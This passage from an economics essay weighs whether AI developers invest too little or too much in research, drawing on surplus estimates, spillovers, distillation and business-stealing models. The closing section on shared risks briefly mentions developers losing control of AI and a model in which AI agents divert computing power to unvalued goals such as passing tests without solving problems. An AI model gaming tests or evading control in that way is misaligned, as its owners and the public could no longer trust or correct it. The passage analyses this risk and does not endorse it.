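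Suppliers' profits can widen the gap between private and social returns. Suppose an experiment requires computing that costs the developer 10, of which 4 is profit for suppliers. The experiment uses only 6 in resources, because the other 4 passes from the developer to its suppliers. If the results are worth 8, the experiment is worthwhile for society, but the developer would turn it down even if it could keep the full 8. Estimating the gap only from the value of research leaves out this effect.

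However, the effect is weaker while chip factories are running at full capacity. A chip that one laboratory uses is unavailable to another, so a high price partly reflects the value of the work the other would have done with it. Cheaper chips would change who did the research more than how much of it took place. Over several years, the effect depends on whether suppliers respond to high profits by building more factories or by restricting output to protect those profits.

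### Can the leading developers keep their prices up?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect developers to lose most of the value they create to the companies above and below them in the supply chain. A business can often switch from one AI model to another by changing a setting in its software, whereas Facebook's users find it hard to leave because their friends are there. Developers also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A million output tokens (fragments of words) cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model. If a developer raised its prices too far, customers would switch to less capable but much cheaper models.

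Another argument is that developers can't stop doing research and collect the profits, because rivals would catch up. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and reinvested its earnings to stay ahead, but it needed a rescue by 1980. On this view, the biggest gains will go to organisations that use AI well, because reorganising work is harder than buying access to a model, and a slightly better model makes little difference in most jobs.

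Anthropic's results since then have been better than this argument suggests. Its second-quarter operating profit was $974 million, up from the $559 million it had told investors to expect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic keeps about 90 per cent of each additional dollar of revenue after the cost of serving it, and customers who were already with Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then. Under the pricing rule above, a margin of 85 per cent would be best for a seller that loses only about 1.2 per cent of its sales when it raises prices by 1 per cent. Business customers may therefore be much less sensitive to price than the consumers Egan and colleagues studied. A shortage of computing power could also explain some of the margin, since a company that can't serve everyone has a reason to charge more.

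Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that developers might also keep customers if their models improve through use, as Google's search engine did when more searches gave it more data to learn from. They think this is most likely in coding and less likely where business customers control their own data. One reader of their essay disputed the importance of open-weight competition, arguing that Chinese models are falling further behind. If so, the leading developers have more room to raise prices.

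Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out costs such as paying staff in shares, fell from 19 to 11 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to an impressive new model from OpenAI and to users' dislike of several of Anthropic's own. High prices therefore seem to depend on having one of the best models.

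Anthropic is also more committed to its suppliers than its customers are to it. By Tully's count it has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and it can't cancel 70 per cent of them. Many of its large customers have no long-term contract. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

More pricing power would give developers a stronger incentive to do research, but fewer people would use AI, as Arrow's argument implies. Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* examines a further problem for countries that import AI from powerful suppliers. The fees go abroad, while the technology lowers the wages of the workers it displaces.

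### Why revenue divided by surplus is not the research wedge

These figures give only a rough estimate of the share that developers capture, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare an American surplus with worldwide revenue. Generative AI earned $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025. Adding this to the July 2025 surplus of $116 billion gives a total value of about $130 billion, of which developers would have received 11 per cent. The corresponding wedge would be about 9, close to the 10 that Epoch AI uses in GATE. With the March 2026 surplus, the share would be 8 per cent and the wedge 13. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate that compared a surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with American revenue of $7 billion, which would imply a wedge of nearly 15.

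None of these numbers is a reliable estimate of the research wedge. The revenue figure is uncertain because it came from a mid-2025 forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had revenue of $17.7 billion that year, although this includes sales to businesses. Comparing worldwide revenue with American surplus also overstates the developers' share, because users in other countries receive surplus too.

Revenue also overstates what a developer gains, because part of it pays for running the models. If running costs were half of the $14.2 billion, developers would have kept about $7 billion of the $179 billion left in March 2026. The captured share would fall from 8 to 4 per cent, and the wedge would rise from 13 to 25. If running costs were only 15 per cent of revenue, as SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic implies, the wedge would be about 15.

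Counting business use could raise or lower the estimated share that developers keep. The surveys include people who use AI at work, but they measure the tools' value to the employee and omit the employer's gain. That gain is hard to see in company accounts. In a survey published by the consulting firm McKinsey in August 2026, 80 per cent of respondents thought that AI had made them more efficient, but only 37 per cent thought that it had raised their company's profits. Some of the benefit may go to the company's customers through lower prices or better service. The share kept by a developer such as Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, will remain largely unknown until somebody measures the surplus from business use.

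The most serious problem is that the surveys measure the value of all AI tools together, whereas a developer choosing its next research project considers only the value of an improvement. Developers can keep a very different share of each. In the earlier example, a user valued one assistant at $50 and a rival assistant at $47. The rival charged $12, so the first developer could charge at most $15. Suppose that research makes the first assistant worth $57 to this user, while the rival's value and price stay the same. The first developer can now charge $22. The user still keeps most of the assistant's total value, but the developer keeps the entire $7 improvement, so the wedge on that improvement is 1 while the lead lasts.

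Once the rival makes the same improvement, the price has to return to $15 and the user receives the whole $7. If the improvement is useful for five years and the lead lasts for one, the developer keeps about a fifth of the improvement's value, so the wedge is about 5. If the lead lasts for three months, the wedge is about 20.

Some evidence suggests that new research earns developers a great deal in the short run. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released in the previous six months. A developer that stopped improving its models could therefore quickly lose most of its sales, so developers have a strong reason to keep investing even if users receive most of the value in the end. Customers also gain from these releases. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of comparable tasks by about 40 per cent.

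## How quickly does one developer's research help its rivals?

How quickly rivals catch up with a leading developer depends on their own research and on knowledge spillovers. Some spillovers continue even when the developer keeps its methods secret.

### How the knowledge gets out

A published paper can give rivals the method. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek's paper described how the company had used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's skills on to smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the largest developers follow the academic literature, so ideas also flow from poorer laboratories to richer ones.

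An open-weight release gives rivals a finished model they can run and adapt. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports that 211 base models appear in 770 entries on a leaderboard kept by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. But a release seldom explains how to build the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for the training data.

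Workers take knowledge with them when they change employers. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tracked the moves of AI workers among more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI, and the effect was two to three times as large as for investment in ordinary information technology. The gain came from workers who left firms with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments. Few of these companies build frontier models, so the study is better evidence that hiring spreads knowledge than of how fast a leading laboratory's secrets spread.

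High pay draws many frontier researchers to the richest developers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million. A developer that hires a rival's researcher pays them for what they know, but the rival that funded the research receives nothing.

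A rival can also train its model on a better model's answers, a practice that developers loosely call distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accused. When American officials claimed in July that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by copying, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

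Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. The savings shrink when the copy is much smaller than the original. R1 correctly answered 71.5 per cent of graduate-level science questions in one test. A distilled model of nearly the same working size scored 62.1 per cent, and one about 25 times smaller scored 33.8 per cent.

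Followers also save money on training material. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, leading American developers pay enormous sums for new datasets and practice environments, which followers later buy at a steep discount. The first buyers in effect cover the cost of creating this material.

Finally, rivals learn a great deal just from knowing that something works, and a developer can't sell a model without revealing that such a model is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Earlier, academics who knew only the outline of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came fairly close to its performance within seven months.

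### Separating shared progress from private methods

These cases show that knowledge moves, but not how much of AI progress it accounts for. Mertens and colleagues approached that question with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked whether better models came from more computing power, from methods that the whole field shared, or from a "secret sauce" known only to one developer. Their regression is

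ln[*yᵢ* / (1 − *yᵢ*)] = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀(*cᵢ*) + *δₜ* + *νⱼ* + *εᵢ*.

Here *yᵢ* is model *i*'s score, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The study estimates training compute, *cᵢ*, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The period effect, *δₜ*, is shared by all models released in the same period, and the developer effect, *νⱼ*, by all models from the same developer. The model effect, *εᵢ*, is the remainder.

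The estimate of *β* is 0.789, so ten times the computing power raises the log-odds by 0.789. This makes it possible to express every other effect as an equivalent amount of computing power. The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.692, and

10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5.

A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much computing power to reach the same score.

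At the frontier, however, computing power accounted for most of a model's performance. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent. The best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Computing power accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which the study summarises as 80 to 90 per cent.

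Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used computing power. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft and Nvidia were about 61 times as efficient. The gap between the most and least efficient of the named developers was about 27-fold. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimates are too imprecise to establish any advantage over small developers. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

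Private and shared methods mattered more for models trained with less computing power. Among major developers, the computing power needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and both kinds of method contributed about equally. Mertens and colleagues infer that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

Closed developers rarely disclose their computing power, so the study used outside estimates for some of the most important models. Computing power was still the main driver when the researchers left those models out. The data also exclude reasoning models, which have since become standard.

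### What a period effect can and cannot show

The 7.5-fold gain is an average that depends heavily on which models the regression includes. The same conversion gives the following results for the study's other regressions.

| Models included | Number | Shared efficiency gain by the last period | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.5-fold | Yes |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2-fold | No |
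| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.7-fold | No |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 51-fold | Yes |

The last figure is so high partly because extra computing power raised scores less in that group, so matching a given improvement would take far more of it. In the full sample, the entire gain came between the first and second periods, with none in the third. If knowledge had flowed steadily from leaders to followers, the gain would probably have been spread more evenly across the periods.

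The period effect shows that models released later did better with the same computing power, whatever the cause, so even a precise estimate of it wouldn't measure spillovers. Developers might have copied one discovery, or each might have paid to make it separately. Better public data or more training aimed at the test itself would also raise the period effect.

The estimate can also miss real spillovers. If DeepSeek's methods helped two rivals and nobody else, most of the benefit would show up in those rivals' developer or model effects. Distillation creates a similar problem, because the study's measure of computing power leaves out the computing power used to train the teacher model. A developer that trained on a rival's answers would look unusually efficient, and the regression would attribute that efficiency to the developer's own proprietary techniques.

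Researchers who want to measure a spillover need to find a case where one developer's research changed for reasons unrelated to its rivals, then track the rivals' results. Bloom and colleagues did this for listed companies, using tax credits that changed the cost of research. Nobody has done the same for frontier AI.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

It is easier to measure how long rivals take to match a model than to explain why they succeed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score on a combined index of tests matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight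 model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Between January and May 2026, open models lagged by an average of four months on Epoch AI's own index, which Epoch AI measured by treating an open model as level once the difference was no longer statistically clear. When it required the open model to score higher, the average rose to six months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

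Public tests probably overstate how well open models perform, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hides part of their technical lead. They earn nothing from customers on that part of the lead until they release the models.

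A small lag between developers doesn't prove that spillovers are large, since a capable rival might have caught up through its own work. Spillovers can also be large when the lag is steady, because if every developer learns equally from the others, the lag stays the same even though each benefits from research it didn't fund.

All these figures describe the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader reached a follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A developer deciding whether to fund research cares about the second, which it can only forecast. It must also consider closed rivals, which may catch up before any open model does.

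The value of a developer's lead also depends on what customers use the model for, not just on how many months the lead lasts. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget that benefits only from cheaper hardware and shared methods. If performance has an upper limit, such as 100 per cent of answers correct, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero. If it has no limit, the gap generally closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. A programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours will eventually see little difference between the two developers' models, while one who wants to hand over increasingly long tasks will keep paying for the better model.

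### From a lag to a captured share

In the earlier example, where an improvement is useful for five years, a 6-month lead gives a captured share of 6/60, or 10 per cent, and a wedge of 10. An 18-month lead raises the captured share to 30 per cent and lowers the wedge to 3.3. These figures assume that the improvement is worth the same amount every month and that the developer keeps none of its value once rivals catch up. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

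| Assumption | Share and wedge, 6-month lead | Share and wedge, 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10%, wedge 10 | 30%, wedge 3.3 |
| Discount future value at 5% a year | 11%, wedge 9.0 | 33%, wedge 3.1 |
| Same discount rate, but value grows 25% a year | 7%, wedge 15 | 21%, wedge 4.7 |
| A quarter of the margin survives after rivals catch up | 33%, wedge 3.1 | 48%, wedge 2.1 |
| Rivals would have made the discovery themselves after two years | 25%, wedge 4.0 | 75%, wedge 1.3 |

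Growth in use raises the wedge because more of the value arrives after the developer's lead has ended. The factors in the last two rows matter more than growth in use. If a developer with a 6-month lead keeps a quarter of its margin after the lead ends, the wedge falls by more than two thirds.

In the last row, the developer's research brings the discovery forward by only two years. Society would have had the improvement for the remaining three years anyway, so those years don't count towards the social value of the research. The developer's lead is therefore a larger share of the years that do count. Several well-funded companies are working on similar problems, so this case may be common. A wedge calculated from the full life of an improvement is therefore likely to be too high.

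Evidence on how much margin survives is mixed. On OpenRouter, where switching is easy, Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a frontier model keeps only about 8 per cent of its initial share after a year, and that newer models from rivals take four fifths of what it loses. Taboga (2026) argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that established developers have more protection than a comparison of models suggests. Customers also buy reliability, contracts they trust and connections to software they already use.

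Market reactions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 fit that argument. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in two Chinese developers of open-weight models fell sharply, Zhipu's by 35 per cent and MiniMax's by 17 per cent. Futures linked to the value of OpenAI fell by 5 per cent, and those linked to Anthropic by 2 per cent. These movements suggest that investors expected the new model to hurt other followers more than the leaders. Taboga treats them as descriptive, because the futures are thinly traded and other news affected prices on the same days.

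### What secrecy gains and costs

While secrecy prolongs a developer's lead, its rivals' users go without the improvement, and the rivals may spend money on finding it again.

Suppose five developers have equal numbers of users, and a new method would be worth 1 a month to each developer's users for 60 months. If only the inventor has the method for the first 6 months, users gain 6 in that period and 270 over the remaining 54 months, a total of 276. If secrecy extends the inventor's lead to 18 months, the total falls to 228. The four rivals also spend 3 each on rediscovering the method, which they could have copied for free if it had been open.

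| Cost of the research | Society's net gain, 6-month lead | Society's net gain, 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 272 | 212 |
| 12 | 0 (the inventor would earn only 6, so it does no research) | 204 |

Secrecy is harmful when the research costs 4, because the inventor would have done it anyway. When the research costs 12, the inventor does it only because secrecy provides a longer lead. Secrecy slows diffusion in both cases, so in this example it benefits society overall only if more than about 23 per cent of projects are of the expensive kind.

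AI developers seem to repeat a good deal of each other's work. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. What they learn from the leaders therefore hasn't removed the need to experiment. However, some of those experiments will produce new discoveries, and the figures on computing power don't separate these from rediscoveries.

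Keeping methods secret also does little to prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers. A developer could prevent it by reserving its best model for itself or for selected customers, but it would then lose sales, and most users would lose the surplus they would have gained from the model.

### Why computing power limits the spillover

A rival that learns a training method still has to buy the chips to use it. Mertens and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how much this matters. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, more computing power raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 2.9, while shared and private methods together raised them by 1.0. A developer that adopted all these methods but kept Llama 2's computing power would have raised its score from 30 to about 54 per cent, far below GPT-4.5's 85.

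If most progress comes from scale, spillovers to rivals are smaller than the speed of copying alone would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods or training on the answers of rivals' models can make up for a tenfold difference. Even a rival that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own.

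Computing power and knowledge are not fully separate, though. Leading developers use most of their computing power for experiments, and the results can leak. Distillation lets a rival obtain some of the benefit of a large training run without paying for it. Some methods, such as the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), also work better at larger scale, so part of the regression's estimated effect of computing power may depend on knowledge.

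Computing power also protects a leader after rivals have matched its model, because running a model for many customers takes chips too. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity.

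## Can competition make developers invest too much instead?

Research can also leave other people worse off. An AI developer that improves its model takes customers from its rivals, and more capable AI may create dangers for the public. The developer considers little or none of these losses when it decides how much to spend. If the losses are larger than the benefits that go to others, the developer will invest more than a social planner would.

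### Taking customers from a rival

Imagine two developers that each have 50 customers and earn a profit of 10 on each. One developer can spend 300 on research that makes its model worth 1 more to each customer. Forty of the rival's customers were almost indifferent between the two models, so they switch. The developer earns an extra 400 and its rival loses 400. Users gain about 70, which is 1 for each of the 50 existing customers and an average of half as much for the 40 who switched, because they gave up a model they had slightly preferred. Society spends 300 for a benefit of 70, and the research wedge is 70/400, or about 0.18.

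The rival can win its customers back by spending 300 on the same improvement. Each developer then has 50 customers again, and together they have spent 600 on improvements worth 100 to users. Neither can safely skip the research, because it would lose 400 to the other.

The result depends on where the new customers come from. If the 40 had not been paying anyone for AI, no rival would have lost profit. The research would have been worth 470 to society and 400 to the developer, for a wedge of about 1.2. In general,

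ξ = 1 + (*U* − *B*)/*P*,

where *P* is the developer's own return, *U* is the value it creates but does not collect, and *B* is the profit it takes from rivals. Developers invest too much when *B* is larger than *U*.

Stanford Economics Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies this argument, from the growth theorists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, to the AI race. It suggests that developers replace their models too quickly for society to get full use out of the old ones. But a lot of business stealing doesn't prove that there is too much research. Lucking and colleagues estimate that, for listed American firms, business stealing makes up about three quarters of the private return, yet the social return is still about four times the private return.

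### A comparison based on AI sales

Zhang and colleagues compared the two effects for AI, using sales records from the OpenRouter marketplace. Business stealing there is intense. By their estimates, a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose almost 90 per cent of its market share within a year.

The calculation uses a logit model, in which each buyer weighs capability against price, with some random variation in taste. In this kind of model, a product that improves draws buyers from every alternative in proportion to the alternative's market share. The calculation gives three leading developers 27 per cent of the market each, and the remaining 19 per cent goes to free and minor models, which earn the leaders nothing. When one leader improves its product, its new customers come from the other 73 per cent of the market, 54 points of which belong to the other two leaders.

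The calculation also assumes static pricing, meaning that each developer charges the most profitable price given its rivals' current prices. Under that assumption, the value that users gain without paying for it equals the profit from all the new customers. The two rise and fall together because buyers who care little about price let the developer charge a high margin, and they also put a high money value on extra capability. Business stealing is the part of that profit that used to go to the other two leaders, so

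*B*/*U* = 0.54/0.73 = 0.74.

The wedge also depends on how much the developer gains. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply the following effects for a small improvement of 0.01 on the capability scale they use.

| Effect of the improvement | Per cent of the developer's profit |
|---|---|
| Existing customers buy more | +1.00 |
| New customers arrive | +2.00 |
| Developer's return | 3.00 |
| Rivals lose profit | −1.48 |
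| Users gain value they don't pay for | +2.00 |
| Society's return | 3.52 |

A planner would therefore value the improvement 17 per cent more than the developer does, a wedge of 1.17. The developer captures about 85 per cent of the improvement's social value, far more than comparisons of developers' revenue with consumer surplus suggest.

The assumptions of logit demand and static pricing guarantee that *B* is smaller than *U* as long as some buyers use free or minor models. The data determine only the size of the gap, which changes with the market share of those models.

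| Share of free and minor models | *B*/*U* | Wedge |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (after May 2025) | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| 19% (latest quarter used) | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| 27% (up to May 2025) | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| 39% (if open-weight models gain as much ground again) | 0.51 | 1.34 |

Better open-weight models raise the wedge because more of a developer's new customers then come from products on which nobody was earning a profit.

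Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption of static pricing and tried gross margins from 40 to 80 per cent with several estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price. The ratio of *B* to *U* then ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, corresponding to wedges from about 3.8 down to 1.06. The high wedges rely on an estimate of price sensitivity that is probably too low. The ratio would exceed 1 only if buyers were more sensitive to price than any of the estimates suggest and developers still earned very high margins.

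The main calculation holds rivals' strategies fixed, but a rival that loses customers may respond by doing more research. To check whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues simulated two developers that decide each month whether to pay for a new release. The table shows annual releases per developer under competition, a cartel that maximises the developers' joint profit, and a planner.

| Cost of a release, as a share of annual market revenue | Cartel | Competition | Planner |
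|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3 | 4 | 6 to 12 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3 to 4 |

Business stealing makes competitors release more often than a cartel would, but the planner would release more often still, because users gain so much from each release. For costs between 1 and 3 per cent of revenue, the simulation produced no stable outcome. The technical frontier in the simulation advances at the same speed whatever developers spend, so the results show how often they would release improvements but provide little evidence about how much research they would do.

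The wedge of 1.17 excludes knowledge spillovers because each developer in the model advances only by buying computing power. If every dollar of private return also produced a dollar of benefit for other researchers, the wedge would be 2.17. The calculation also counts the gains of the software companies that buy AI on OpenRouter but not those of their customers. The 1.17 is best read as an estimate of the net effect of business stealing and the direct buyers' gains. A full estimate would add the benefits to other researchers and to the buyers' customers.

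### A race for a few dominant positions

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes instead that AI firms invest too much. It models the AI boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. Each firm invests to improve its own chances of winning and ignores how this reduces its rivals' chances. Using company accounts and disclosed deals to set the model's parameters, the paper estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, rising to about three times the efficient amount when buyers respond less to price.

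A simpler contest with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Total revenue is 20 times the square root of total investment, and each developer's share of revenue equals its share of investment. For now, the example leaves out any value users receive beyond what they pay.

| Who decides | Total investment | Total revenue | Surplus | Surplus if revenue is a quarter lower than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
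| A planner | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Two competitors | 225 | 300 | 75 | 0 |
| Three competitors | 278 | 333 | 56 | −28 |
| Ten competitors | 361 | 380 | 19 | −76 |

With three competitors, the last unit of investment earns the developer making it 1 unit of revenue, just enough to cover its cost. But 0.4 of that comes from rivals, so total revenue rises by only 0.6. Overinvestment is greater when total revenue rises less in response to investment. If total revenue rose with the fourth root of investment instead of the square root, three competitors would invest 4.3 times the efficient amount, compared with 2.8 times in the table. A similar effect may explain why the BIS estimate rises when demand is less elastic, since extra capacity then lowers prices more and adds less to total revenue.

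The last column of the table illustrates the paper's other concern, that the more firms invest, the better the technology has to perform to justify the spending. Firms in the BIS model also borrow, take stakes in one another, and rush to commit money early to get a head start. If revenue is lower than expected, they have to sell at low prices AI hardware that has few other uses. Losses at one firm can then spread to its lenders and partners.

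The BIS's annual report on the world economy, *Progress and peril* (2026), puts planned AI investment by the five largest cloud companies at more than $1 trillion for 2025 and 2026 combined. It compares the boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century and the dotcom boom of the 1990s, when real technical breakthroughs attracted more money than their commercial returns could justify. Those episodes show that investors can overspend on a useful technology, but not that society lost overall, because users may have gained a great deal from canals and railways that ruined their shareholders.

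### Why the two estimates disagree

The disagreement is easier to judge with both results in the same units. If the value of investment rises with the square root of spending, a wedge of 1.17 means developers spend about 73 per cent of what a planner would. Spending 1.5 times the planner's amount corresponds to a wedge of 0.82, and spending three times the planner's amount corresponds to 0.58.

Part of the difference comes from what the firms are buying. *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the excess in the BIS model as computing capacity, whereas Zhang and colleagues value improvements in AI models. Computing capacity used for one customer isn't available to another, and building it teaches rivals very little, so a company that builds a data centre captures more of the benefit than one that discovers a new method. The industry could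 therefore have too many data centres and too little research. But the two are hard to separate, because developers use much of their computing power for experiments. Overbuilding could make research cheaper for a while, but a bust that cut off funding would probably reduce both research and construction.

The two analyses also treat rivals differently. Zhang and colleagues' main result concerns the value of one developer's improvement when the others carry on as before. In the BIS contest, each firm's spending gives the others a reason to spend more or commit sooner. The simulated release race suggests that such responses don't necessarily reverse the case for more investment. But the frontier in that simulation advances by itself, so the simulation can't rule out an excessive race to push it forward.

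Developers also invest more when small leads bring large rewards than when buyers spread themselves across several good models. In the simple contest above, a developer that invests 10 per cent more than a rival earns 10 per cent more revenue. If it earned 12 per cent more, three competitors would raise their total investment from 278 to 374, and their surplus would fall from 56 to 13. OpenRouter has features of both kinds of market. Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue there in 106 of 116 weeks, but its share moved between a third and two thirds, and three developers each kept more than 5 per cent throughout the last year. A lead on OpenRouter is valuable, but so far it hasn't driven out the competition. The market for large corporate contracts may work differently.

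The value that users receive without paying can change whether developers invest too much. In the simple contest, if users gain an extra 50 cents for each dollar of revenue, the efficient investment rises from 100 to 225, which is what two competitors would spend together. If users gain an extra dollar for each dollar of revenue, the efficient investment is 400, and even ten competitors together spend too little. Nobody has measured this ratio for the next improvement in AI, and it can't be calculated from the surveys of total surplus.

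Neither estimate settles the question. The BIS result is a reason to doubt that more spending on AI infrastructure would benefit society. The OpenRouter result is better evidence about research, but its wedge of 1.17 is a much smaller correction than the 10 that Epoch AI uses in GATE.

### Risks that fall on everyone

More capable AI might help criminals attack computer systems, or its developers might lose control of it. A developer would suffer part of the damage itself, but most of it would fall on other people. If *H* is the expected harm to others from one more unit of research, the formula for the wedge becomes

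ξ = 1 + (*U* − *B* − *H*)/*P*.

Even a very unlikely harm can cancel a positive wedge if it is large enough. The table uses the example of an extra $1 billion of private return from research and a possible catastrophe that would cost other people $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output.

| Wedge before counting the risk | Uncounted harm that would reduce it to 1 | Equivalent added chance of catastrophe |
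|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | $0.17 billion | 1 in 590,000 |
| 2.7 | $1.7 billion | 1 in 59,000 |
| 4.2 | $3.2 billion | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10 | $9 billion | 1 in 11,000 |

For an extra $100 billion of private return and a wedge of 2.7, the threshold would be an added 0.17 per cent chance of catastrophe. Nobody can measure a research budget's effect on that risk so precisely, so the sign of the full wedge depends on a judgment about risk. The calculation should also count only harm that would not have happened anyway. If a rival would have built an equally dangerous system six months later, the harm from the first developer's research is six extra months of danger plus any preparation time society loses.

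*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how such a risk affects the speed of research. Three laboratories divide their computing power between serving customers, improving their AI models and studying safety. The analysis covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger rises as the AI models become more capable and progress speeds up, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe would destroy every laboratory's prospects, but each laboratory counts only its own share of the expected loss from the danger it adds.

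In Gan's baseline, the three competing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions rather than findings. If one rule set the same research share for all three laboratories to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 per cent. The model is more informative about what causes this difference in risk. The laboratories compete for commercial leadership, and they don't count the danger to others. Competition explains 65 per cent of the difference and the uncounted danger explains the rest, averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, competition explains 44 per cent.

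Gan's comparison leaves out the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the laboratories. A social planner might therefore choose a pace faster or slower than 69 months. The model also can't reproduce the assumed race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent.

In this model, knowledge spillovers can usefully restrain an excessive race by weakening the incentive to invest. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would bring all of them closer to danger. They would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late or not at all, so the effect would be weaker.

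In other models, too, competition can make firms move too fast, though not in every case. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, particularly when their systems are built on similar technology. But firms may also wait for a rival to try a risky product, so that they can learn from its experience without taking the risk themselves. This is an ordinary spillover of knowledge, in this case about safety, and it leads too few firms to enter the market.

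Risk can also affect how much computing capacity companies should install. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers firms whose AI agents may divert computing power from useful work to a goal their owners don't value, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. More diversion across the economy raises the probability of a loss that affects every firm. An investor treats that probability as fixed, because one firm's capacity barely changes it.

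Pinter identifies three costs that such an investor ignores:

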